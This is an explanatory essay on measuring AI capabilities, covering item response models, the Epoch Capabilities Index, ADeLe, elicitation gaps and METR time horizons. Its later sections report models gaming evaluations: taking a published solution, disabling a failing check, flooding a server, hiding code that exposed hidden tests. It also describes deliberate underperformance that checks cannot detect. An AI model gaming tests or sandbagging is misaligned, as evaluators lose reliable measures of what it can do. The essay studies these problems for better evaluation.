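An adaptive test chooses its items as the system answers them. It begins with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, the software re-estimates the system's ability from all the answers so far and picks the unused item that provides the most information at that estimate. If all the items have the same slope, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate, so a success usually leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one. The test stops when the standard error of the estimate is small enough. Strong and weak systems may both succeed on about half their items, and in that case the difference in their ability shows in the difficulty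 of the items they reached and hardly at all in their percentages.

Adaptive testing would save a lot of money on expensive tasks, such as publishing an app, which costs $1,000. But it relies on earlier difficulty estimates, usually from older models. If different tasks are hard for a new model, the software will choose tasks poorly and give the wrong amount of credit for each success.

### The benchmark's own items and the wider class

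The items an evaluator can choose from are themselves a sample. The accounting company cares about its 200 old faults only because they resemble faults that customers have yet to report. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces NIST AI 800-3 (2026) and distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

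Suppose the company runs its system five times on every fault, and 80% of the runs succeed. At one extreme, the system repairs the same 160 faults every time and never repairs the other 40. Its benchmark accuracy is then 80% with no real uncertainty, because more runs would give the same result. But a fresh set of 200 faults might contain more or fewer that it can't repair, so its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. At the other extreme, every fault has the same 80% chance of repair on each run. The choice of faults then makes no difference, and after 1,000 runs the margin is about 2.5 points for both benchmark and generalized accuracy.

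Evaluators often calculate the margin by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. NIST finds that this gives valid margins for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who expects to ask other science questions would have little reason to prefer the higher-scoring model in such a pair.

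NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In their simplest form, these resemble the two-parameter model with all slopes equal, so the chance of success depends on the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. They add the assumption that the difficulties are random draws from a wider population of questions. The software estimates how much difficulty varies in that population, which allows conclusions about questions outside the benchmark. NIST tried the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those of simpler methods, but with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on the extra assumptions, though the method provides some ways to check those assumptions.

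Mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The 22 AI models included a group that averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, word problems about small tables and arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, the group's results were more consistent between attempts but varied more between questions. The reverse was true for the arguments. This matters when deciding whether to run a system several times, because repetition does little for a question that the system nearly always gets wrong. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has developed a similar framework called HiBayES for small, nested sets of test results.

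None of these methods can show that the benchmark resembles the wider class. If customers' faults differ in kind from the 200 old ones, the margin of error around generalized accuracy will be correct only for faults like the old ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies the two-parameter model on a larger scale by treating each benchmark as if it were a single item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out the approach: *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places the capabilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on one numerical scale. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combined 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, but there is enough overlap to link the rest. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

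performance(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b[*C*_m − *D*_b])

where *C*_m is the capability of model *m* (its ECI), *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope of WeirdML is 0.08 and that of ARC-AGI is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the figures are 59% and 72%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ECI on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML therefore stays useful over a wider range of models, while ARC-AGI distinguishes better between models close to its difficulty.

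Epoch AI models each benchmark score with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, because a score is a fraction rather than a single success or failure. The spread is widest around an expected score of 50% and narrows towards either end. The method is Bayesian. It starts with wide ranges of possible capabilities and difficulties, uses the scores to work out which combinations are plausible, and reports the average capability for each model with a 90% interval. The index includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

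In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, the formula gives Astra 50%. It gives Fable 5.2 about 74% if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 60% if it is as shallow as WeirdML. Epoch AI found that the leading score had been rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Fable 5.2 was above that trend, though Bogaart and colleagues note that it is only one data point.

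The new Bayesian method, which Epoch AI adopted that autumn, also allows direct comparisons. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking would show Astra ahead of both, but its lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance. These probabilities are valid only if the statistical model behind the index is right, and they don't account for the possibility that a single scale is the wrong way to describe ability.

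Epoch AI fits all the data together, so adding a benchmark or another model can slightly change a model's published score even if nobody has retested it. Some of the data come from developers, who may publish their most flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

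### Rating the items by rubric

In the Epoch index, a benchmark counts as hard when models do badly on it, so its difficulty depends on which models Epoch AI included. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) instead derives difficulty from the content of each item. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues present the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the *Nature* version of which appeared on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes it as a response to tests that overfit to particular groups of AI systems.

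The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each with a scale of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how much it contains, features that make it harder without requiring more of any ability. For each level, the rubric describes what an item demands and gives three examples. A well-known puzzle about false beliefs asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without her knowing. It may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

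The volume scale shows why such features need separate treatment. If an exercise has ten simple additions and counts only when all ten are right, a system that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time. This makes the exercise look fairly hard, although it requires no more mathematics than a single addition. A nineteenth rating, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a system can get multiple-choice questions right by luck.

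The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 16,108 items from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks. Each item has 18 ratings, which makes 289,944 in total, far too many for people to do. A language model, GPT-4o, applied the rubrics, and the researchers compared a portion of its ratings with human ones. They then tested 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted success against the level of demand and summarised the curve as an ability. In item response theory, the usual summary would be the level of demand at which the chance of success falls to 50%.

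The result is a profile of 18 abilities, and a new system can get one by taking the test alone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give a simplified example with four abilities in the preprint of the paper. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item needs 4 in the second ability and the system has only 2. Its strength in the third ability doesn't help. An index with one number per model could not represent this.

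To predict results, the researchers trained an assessor, a separate program that uses an item's ratings to estimate whether a given system will succeed on it. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks. That figure is hard to judge by itself, because always predicting success for a system that succeeds on 80% of items would be right 80% of the time. A comparison is more informative. Zhou and colleagues found that their assessors did better than programs that predicted success from the item's text without any ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks the assessors had not seen in training. These results are for new test items, so they don't show how the system will behave with a customer's vague report or a tight budget.

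The ratings also showed that many benchmarks had too few easy or hard items testing the intended ability, or placed substantial demands on other abilities. These extra demands resemble the auxiliary task demands that Millière and Rathkopf described, and the ratings measure how large they are.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in models

A construct is the attribute a test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that attribute. For human tests, much of this evidence comes from patterns in how people perform. Someone who cannot add two-digit numbers is unlikely to pass a university mathematics exam, so an arithmetic score is some evidence of general mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues point out that language models may solve very hard university-level problems and still struggle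 with some basic arithmetic. For such a model, an arithmetic score may not indicate general mathematical ability in the same way.

The objection has some direct support. NIST estimated the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond questions from the results of 22 models, and these estimates correlated only weakly with the difficulty levels assigned by the questions' human writers. In the middle of the range, questions labelled as hard for undergraduates were about as hard for the models as questions labelled as suitable for experts. This may be because people and models find different questions hard, but NIST also allows that the labels may have been a poor guide to difficulty even for people.

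If difficulty differs between people and models, a test calibrated on people can give a badly wrong estimate of a model's ability. Suppose a person and a model both have an ability of 1, the slope is 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0 for people but 2 for models. The person has a 73% chance of getting it right, and the model 27%. Psychometricians check for this by comparing how members of different groups with the same overall score do on each item. If one group still finds an item harder, the item is measuring something besides the ability being tested.

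Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody has to use measures of how difficult tasks are for humans. The Epoch index estimates difficulty only from models' results. ADeLe starts from human psychology but leaves out constructs that seem less useful for AI systems, such as working memory and processing speed, and its success on new tasks is evidence that the remaining constructs measure something real. Zhou and colleagues accept that every such taxonomy reflects a culture, partly because they want people to understand the results.

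The reply seems to support using the scale to predict results more than it supports claims about what the scale measures. A scale calibrated on models will rank them consistently even if it partly measures familiarity with published test questions, and the formula would fit just as well. Calling the scale "reasoning" or "general capability" requires further evidence, such as success on items that demand reasoning but are unlike anything in the training data.

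### One number, several abilities or the size of the model

Epoch AI itself calls the assumption that one number can capture a model's capability over-simplified. Models with similar overall scores can differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a comparison from autumn 2026, used an earlier fit of the index, in which Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If the accounting company's faults resemble the software benchmarks, it would have chosen the wrong model for its repairs by relying on the overall index.

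Epoch AI addresses this by publishing separate indices for software, mathematics and hacking alongside the general one. A score of 160 in mathematics means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI concedes that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being excellent in its field. Separate indices require more data, however, and a model needs informative results on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get one.

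How many abilities an estimate should include is an open question. Factor analysis is a technique for finding a few underlying quantities that would explain why many scores rise and fall together. Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier analyses of language models that gave different answers. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found one general factor. Both results depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers included.

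A general factor might also reflect only size. Larger networks with more training tend to do better at almost everything, so scores across any mix of small and large models will rise together. Meta released four versions of its LLaMA model on the same day in February 2023, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion adjustable values. In Epoch AI's data, their scores are 96, 100, 107 and 110, in order of size. Similarly, if a researcher tests children aged 5 to 15, their vocabulary and arithmetic scores will correlate strongly, mainly because older children are better at both.

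A fifteen-year-old can do more arithmetic than a five-year-old, and if size likewise makes a model more capable, the index is right to give a larger model a higher score. But the effect of size doesn't show that models have a single ability. To test that, researchers would need to see whether scores still rise together among models of similar size and training. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that they don't. In the three families of models they tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, while reasoning, learning and the modelling of other minds improved in models that worked through a problem before answering. This favours reporting a profile of abilities over a single number, although the 15 models tested are now old and the pattern may have changed.

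Even a good profile of tested abilities may miss some of what work requires. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own office to six models, including the two at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Whether the scale does more than rank

A higher score means a higher estimate of ability, but the step from 150 to 160 may not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 160 to 170. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, though the test results alone cannot establish this.

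To see why, take three systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2, which are equally spaced. Now replace every ability and difficulty with a new number, e^θ for abilities and e^*b* for difficulties. The three systems then have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first. If the formula changes to match, with *A* for the new ability and *B* for the new difficulty, it becomes

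*P* = *A*^*a* / (*A*^*a* + *B*^*a*)

and gives exactly the same probability for every system on every item. No amount of testing could show which version is correct. The systems keep their order in both, but on one scale progress is steady and on the other it accelerates.

The argument for the usual scale is that equal distances on it have a definite meaning in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success by 2.2, wherever the model starts. This is a good reason to prefer that scale, but it doesn't make each 10 points equally valuable or equally hard to achieve, as Epoch AI acknowledges. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete.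 A steady climb on the index therefore corresponded to exponential growth in the length of those tasks.

This affects how far claims about the pace of progress can be trusted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the scale to forecast capabilities and to detect sudden accelerations, which might occur if AI systems took over AI research. In simulations, Epoch AI could detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. An acceleration on the index is still informative because the researchers fixed the scale before looking for accelerations. It would be more convincing if it also appeared on a measure with a natural unit, such as hours of work.

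### More ability never hurts, and the system was trying

All of these estimates depend on the assumption that greater ability never lowers the chance of success. In the two-parameter model, this holds whenever the slope is positive, and Epoch AI allows only positive slopes. The assumption is reasonable for repairing faults, but it fails when a benchmark's answer key contains an error, because more able systems are then less likely to give the recorded answer. It can also fail for behaviour that isn't simply a success or a failure. A weak accounting system may be unable to suppress a warning, a better one may do it often, and the best may find the cause of the fault instead. The chance of suppression would rise and then fall as ability increases, so extending the model to propensities requires a different curve.

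The formula also has no term for effort. It treats every failure as evidence of low ability or high difficulty, which is correct only if the system was doing its best. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 takes a test whose items all have a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, so that its expected score is 50%. If it declines 30% of the items at random and the evaluators count these as failures, its expected score falls to 35% and its estimated ability to 0.38. If many models decline the same items, estimating abilities and difficulties together will also overstate the difficulty of those items, and therefore the ability of any model that attempts them.

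A small computing budget has the same effect. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a larger token budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by about 12 percentage points on average. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a rise from 50% to 62% equals about 6 points of ECI, or more than five months of progress at the recent rate. The full index would move less, because it draws on many benchmarks. But Epoch AI acknowledges that estimates vary with how evaluators run the tests, and wants them to make their scores more comparable.

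Evaluators can sometimes detect a lack of effort in the pattern of results. According to the formula, a system that solves most of the hard faults should solve nearly all of the easy ones, so a run of easy failures is a reason to read the records. This check works for refusals and broken tools, but it would not catch a system that solved the easy faults and deliberately failed the hard ones, because its results would look the same as those of a weaker system doing its best.

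## Is a maximal score an upper bound or a lower bound?

If a system repaired 60% of the faults in a test, a safety researcher will usually call that a lower bound on what the system can do, because someone else may get a higher score from it. A buyer would do better to treat the same 60% as an upper bound on how well the system will do in everyday use, which seldom goes as well as a test.

Let *D* be the system's average rate of success in deployment, *E* the best rate that the evaluators drew out, and *M* the best rate that anyone could draw out. Then, under certain conditions,

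*D* ≤ *E* ≤ *M*

The maximal score, *E*, is an upper bound on deployed performance, *D*, and a lower bound on capability, *M*. The difference between *E* and *M* is the elicitation gap. These bounds assume that all three quantities refer to the same model, mix of tasks and rule for what counts as a success. If customers send in easier faults than those in the benchmark, *D* can exceed *E* even though the evaluators made no mistake.

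### An example with three set-ups

Suppose customers can run the accounting company's repair system in three ways. A plain chat window repairs 20% of their faults, a simple scaffold repairs 35%, and an elaborate scaffold with a large budget repairs 60%. Half of the customers use the chat window, 30% use the simple scaffold and 20% use the elaborate one. Their average rate of success is

*D* = 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.2 × 60% = 32.5%

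Evaluators who try all three set-ups on the same faults will report an *E* of 60%. *D* cannot be higher, because an average never exceeds the largest number being averaged. This assumes only that the evaluators found a set-up at least as good as any the customers use.

Some months later, a programmer publishes a scaffold that repairs 75% of the faults. *M* was therefore at least 75% all along, and the evaluators' 60% remains a correct lower bound on it. But 60% may no longer be an upper bound on *D*. If a fraction *f* of customers, spread evenly over the three groups, adopt the new scaffold, *D* becomes 32.5% + 42.5% × *f*, which exceeds 60% once about 65% of them have switched. The company can plan its support staff around this average, but anyone worried about misuse has to consider the best-equipped user, who exceeds 60% as soon as one customer switches.

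Customers can also beat *E* without any new tools. Suppose half of the faults are in calculations and half are in the display. One scaffold repairs 80% of calculation faults and 40% of display faults, or 60% overall. Another repairs 30% of calculation faults and 70% of display faults, or 50% overall. Evaluators who look for the best single scaffold will report 60%, but customers who choose the better scaffold for each type of fault will repair 75%. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the best result for each type of task.

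The limit also covers only repairs, the behaviour that the evaluators tried to maximise. The system might suppress warnings every day for customers who just want the message to go away, even if it never did so in the test.

### Users who have more than the evaluators had

Evaluators often have advantages over the public. UK AISI, for instance, tests models' hacking ability with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off, a combination ordinary users do not get. But there are far more users, and they can keep looking for better methods long after the evaluators publish their score.

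*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from hacking. In the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Researchers on a later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several. An upper bound of 5% would have been too low by a factor of 14 as soon as users built a similar scaffold.

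The number of attempts alone can make *D* ≤ *E* false. If the evaluators allowed only one attempt and measured a 60% success rate, a customer who can check the repair and make a second, independent attempt will succeed 84% of the time.

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that tests can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with specialists, a large budget and probably secret methods. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model have an advantage, but it disappears if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for anyone to download.

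*E* is therefore hard to use as a limit when the test conditions aren't reported. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Readers who don't know the tools, budget and number of attempts behind a score can't tell which users it applies to.

### Successes that overstate ability

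*E* ≤ *M* holds only if the successes in the test are genuine. The best-known exception is memorisation, when the test's answers were in the model's training data. Kapoor and colleagues add that keeping the test items secret may not be enough, because training data can include close paraphrases of them. Developers also train models on tasks that increasingly resemble benchmarks, since any task defined precisely enough to score automatically can also be used for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of multiple-choice tests in which models find the right answer through shortcuts.

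Models that can use tools may also cheat during the test. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on a search of the centre's old test records for cheating. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model gets hold of the answer while working, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. Solution contamination can happen even if the model's training ended before the benchmark existed.

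On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles taken from past competitions, CAISI found OpenAI's GPT-5 downloading a contestant's published solution and submitting the secret string it contained. On a software benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a fault that caused an internal check to fail, but it disabled the check instead. On another hacking benchmark, several models had to take down a server by exploiting a particular weakness, but some flooded it with data until it stopped responding.

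Cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records and about the same share of the software records, but in 4.8% of the records from the server benchmark. The first two figures would hardly change a score, and the third matters only for some interpretations of it. Flooding a server doesn't show that a model can exploit the weakness, but it does take the server down, and someone who wants to know whether the model can disrupt a business may count that as a success.

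Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that exposed the hidden tests. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures (its usual practice), 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

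Counting the cheating runs as successes could easily push *E* above *M*. Counting them as failures avoids that, but it can leave *E* far below *M*, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. In this case, a propensity to cheat made the capability harder to measure, because the records of those runs don't show whether the model could have succeeded without cheating.

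Evaluators also have to notice the cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some hacking tests, and that cheating showed no clear trend with capability. Asking the models about it was of limited use, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Institute staff read test records by hand before publishing capability estimates, and use a language model to flag suspicious runs. They warn that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

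Blind test data are a partial remedy. In 2026, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on data kept in a closed environment. Its first tasks concern quantum devices, genomics and events in videos. Models cannot have trained on data that nobody outside has seen, and they cannot look up a published solution. But blind data do not correct a faulty scoring rule. NIST also cautions in its *FAQs* that, with so few datasets, readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

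Luck can also raise a score above *M*. A system whose best true rate is 60% will repair 34 or more of 50 faults, a score of at least 68%, about one time in six. Scoring the system on more faults makes such a result less likely, and a held-out set removes the extra inflation from picking the highest-scoring of several prompts.

### Rare successes over many attempts

A limit on a rate is easy to mistake for a limit on a count. Suppose the evaluators have measured perfectly, and a system succeeds at some harmful task in 1% of attempts. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts should expect about ten successes. The chance of at least one is

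1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

The rate is still 1%, and the evaluators' limit on it still holds.

If a system fails all 100 trials of a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% by the usual 95% standard, because the chance of 100 failures in a row at that rate is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A 3% rate would mean about 30 successes in 1,000 attempts. For larger tests, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal treatment of this bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a success. Ruling out a rate of one in a million by the same standard would take about three million.

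Kaur uses this to work out which safety claims a test can support. In a red-team test, evaluators try to make a model behave harmfully. If a model passes all 520 prompts in such a test, that result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harm is 0.5% than if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A clean result from a modest test is therefore informative about common harms, but no practical list of prompts is long enough to provide good evidence about very rare ones.

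A skilled search can provide stronger evidence than a longer list of prompts. If a team would draw harmful behaviour out of an unsafe model 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time, it is nine times as likely to fail with the acceptable model as with the unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence when distinguishing a 0.1% rate of harm from a 0.05% rate. The 90% and 10% are invented for illustration, though, and a team that has never seen an unsafe model of the relevant kind has no good way to estimate its own chance of success.

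Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful response. They found that the largest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A small trial in which every response was safe can therefore still contain information about how a model will respond to billions of requests.

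All these calculations assume that attempts are roughly independent, which they often aren't. If the 1% arises because the system always completes one task in a hundred and always fails the rest, it will still fail those other tasks after 1,000 attempts at each. Real results tend to lie between that case and full independence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

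Whether a low success rate is reassuring also depends on how many successes are needed. A hacker may need only one, but a system that has to complete 24 steps in a row, with a 90% chance at each, will finish only about 8% of the time. METR's 2024 example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities uses average success rates for this reason, since most of its tasks are routine steps that a system would have to perform reliably to gather money and computers. For dangers where one success is enough, METR suggests giving the system about ten times the budget and letting it decide how to divide this between attempts. It advises against a threshold of "at least one success", because the result would vary greatly by chance and evaluators could rerun the test until they got the answer they wanted.

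### Whether tests can set an upper limit on capability

Barnett and Thiergart argue that behavioural tests cannot show what a system is unable to do. A system that succeeds at a task can do it, but one that fails might still succeed under other conditions. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the system's best performance. More training, a new scaffold or an unforeseen way of using the model might turn a failure into a success, as happened with the buffer overflows. A model may even learn a missing skill from the text it reads while working, so weak results on each part of a dangerous job do not guarantee that it would stay weak during the job itself.

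Barnett and Thiergart don't apply the argument equally to every risk. To judge misuse, evaluators need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out, which a sufficiently good team could in principle discover. They are more worried about AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, because such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator had drawn out. A model may also underperform on purpose, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give no upper limit on capability unless the model cooperates.

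Defenders of capability tests can accept much of this and reply that a safety policy doesn't need *M*. It needs a limit with a margin, in the way that an engineer rates a bridge well below the load that would break it. METR's example protocol shows how this might work. METR sorts its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, each covering times four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get a total *L*, and converts it into a horizon in hours:

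*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of METR's examples, the success rates from the easiest level to the hardest are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0%. These add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

The developer then raises the score to allow for possible improvements after the test, such as better scaffolds or further training, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. Suppose experts judge that a system with a horizon of 8 hours could be dangerous, and that later work might add one full level to *L*. One level multiplies the horizon by four, so the highest acceptable test score is 2 hours. The system with 1.7 hours would pass unless its margin of error extends past 2 hours. If it does, METR's rule for a 95% standard is to keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval lies below the limit, correcting for early stopping, or else to treat the system as over the limit.

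In 2024, METR was not willing to defend a general threshold, but as a very conservative starting point it suggested that a system with a measured horizon under 1 hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer scaled it up fourfold. That threshold is of little use for current models, since GPT-5 already had a horizon of over two hours in 2025. But METR has used similar reasoning with higher figures. It put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because it believed nothing critical to risk had changed in the design, the training incentives or what the model could access.

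Choosing the size of the margin is the hard part. In 2024, METR made a first estimate using 195 moderately easy tasks. Agents built on the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of them. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%, about as large a gain as METR found in going from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools, new prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the figure to 38%, but the gain could have been due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that a model may be hard to improve dramatically if its developer has already trained it to act as an agent.

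The buffer overflow result is a reason not to rely too much on that conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo had also received further training from its developer, yet a scaffold still raised its score on one type of attack from 5% to 71%. An average over many kinds of task can hide a large gain on a single dangerous one, and METR noted that dangerous skills might have more room for improvement because OpenAI had not been optimising for them. METR also had not tried some known techniques, including training on human demonstrations and fine-tuning with full access to the model.

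Under the protocol's practical test, elicitation has gone far enough if another team could not quickly and predictably do better. METR considers a month of failed attempts by a developer's team moderately good evidence that nobody else will achieve huge gains without a large effort. It adds that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents could make the improvement easy later. This seems a reasonable basis for a temporary limit on misuse, provided the developer repeats the test as methods improve. It is a weaker reply to the worry about systems with goals of their own, because evidence about what human teams can draw out does not show what such a system could do with its own abilities.

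### Tests that are hard enough

A margin doesn't help if the test can't show where a system starts to fail. When a system solves nearly every task, the lower end of its estimated time horizon is still reliable, but the upper end can be very uncertain. Excluding the cheating runs, METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

This became a general problem in 2026. In March, METR explained in a note that its results depended more on analysis choices as models approached the top of its task suite. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. In May, METR added a notice to its published results saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

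A month later, METR tried to find a quick upper bound on the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR reported that it could not bound the model's capabilities with these tasks. In place of a limit from the test, METR gave its expert judgement that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend among earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had seen during the test, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success.

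Evaluators can write harder tasks, but longer tasks cost more. An evaluator who timed two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the tasks may be too easy for the latest models by the time they are ready. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

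The update nevertheless extended the range of the test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can still fail at tasks like these, so the tasks may provide an upper bound for a while longer. But a tight bound requires hundreds of attempts, which are expensive because people have to judge many of the results, and nobody yet knows how much better the models would do after a serious effort at elicitation.

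## Why does behaviour in deployment differ from the maximal score?

The accounting company's system repaired 160 of 200 faults in its test but only 90 of 200 in use, where it also suppressed the warning for a dozen others. In use, then, the system succeeded less often and sometimes chose a different action. Better tools or a larger budget could raise the number of repairs, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the model from suppressing warnings.

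### Ten successes in a row

If a system succeeds in 90% of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

The system's chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, or pass@10, is practically 100%. An evaluator who keeps the best of ten runs will therefore form a very different opinion of the system from a customer who needs all ten to work. To have a 90% chance of succeeding in all ten, the system would need a success rate of about 99% per run.

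A system that always repairs 90% of faults and never repairs the others still has a 35% chance of repairing all of ten faults picked at random. But if one job comes back every month, the system has a 90% chance of a perfect record. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by researchers at Princeton University, points out that this difference matters because a company can find the tasks a system always fails and give them to someone else, but can't do this if the failures fall on different tasks each time.

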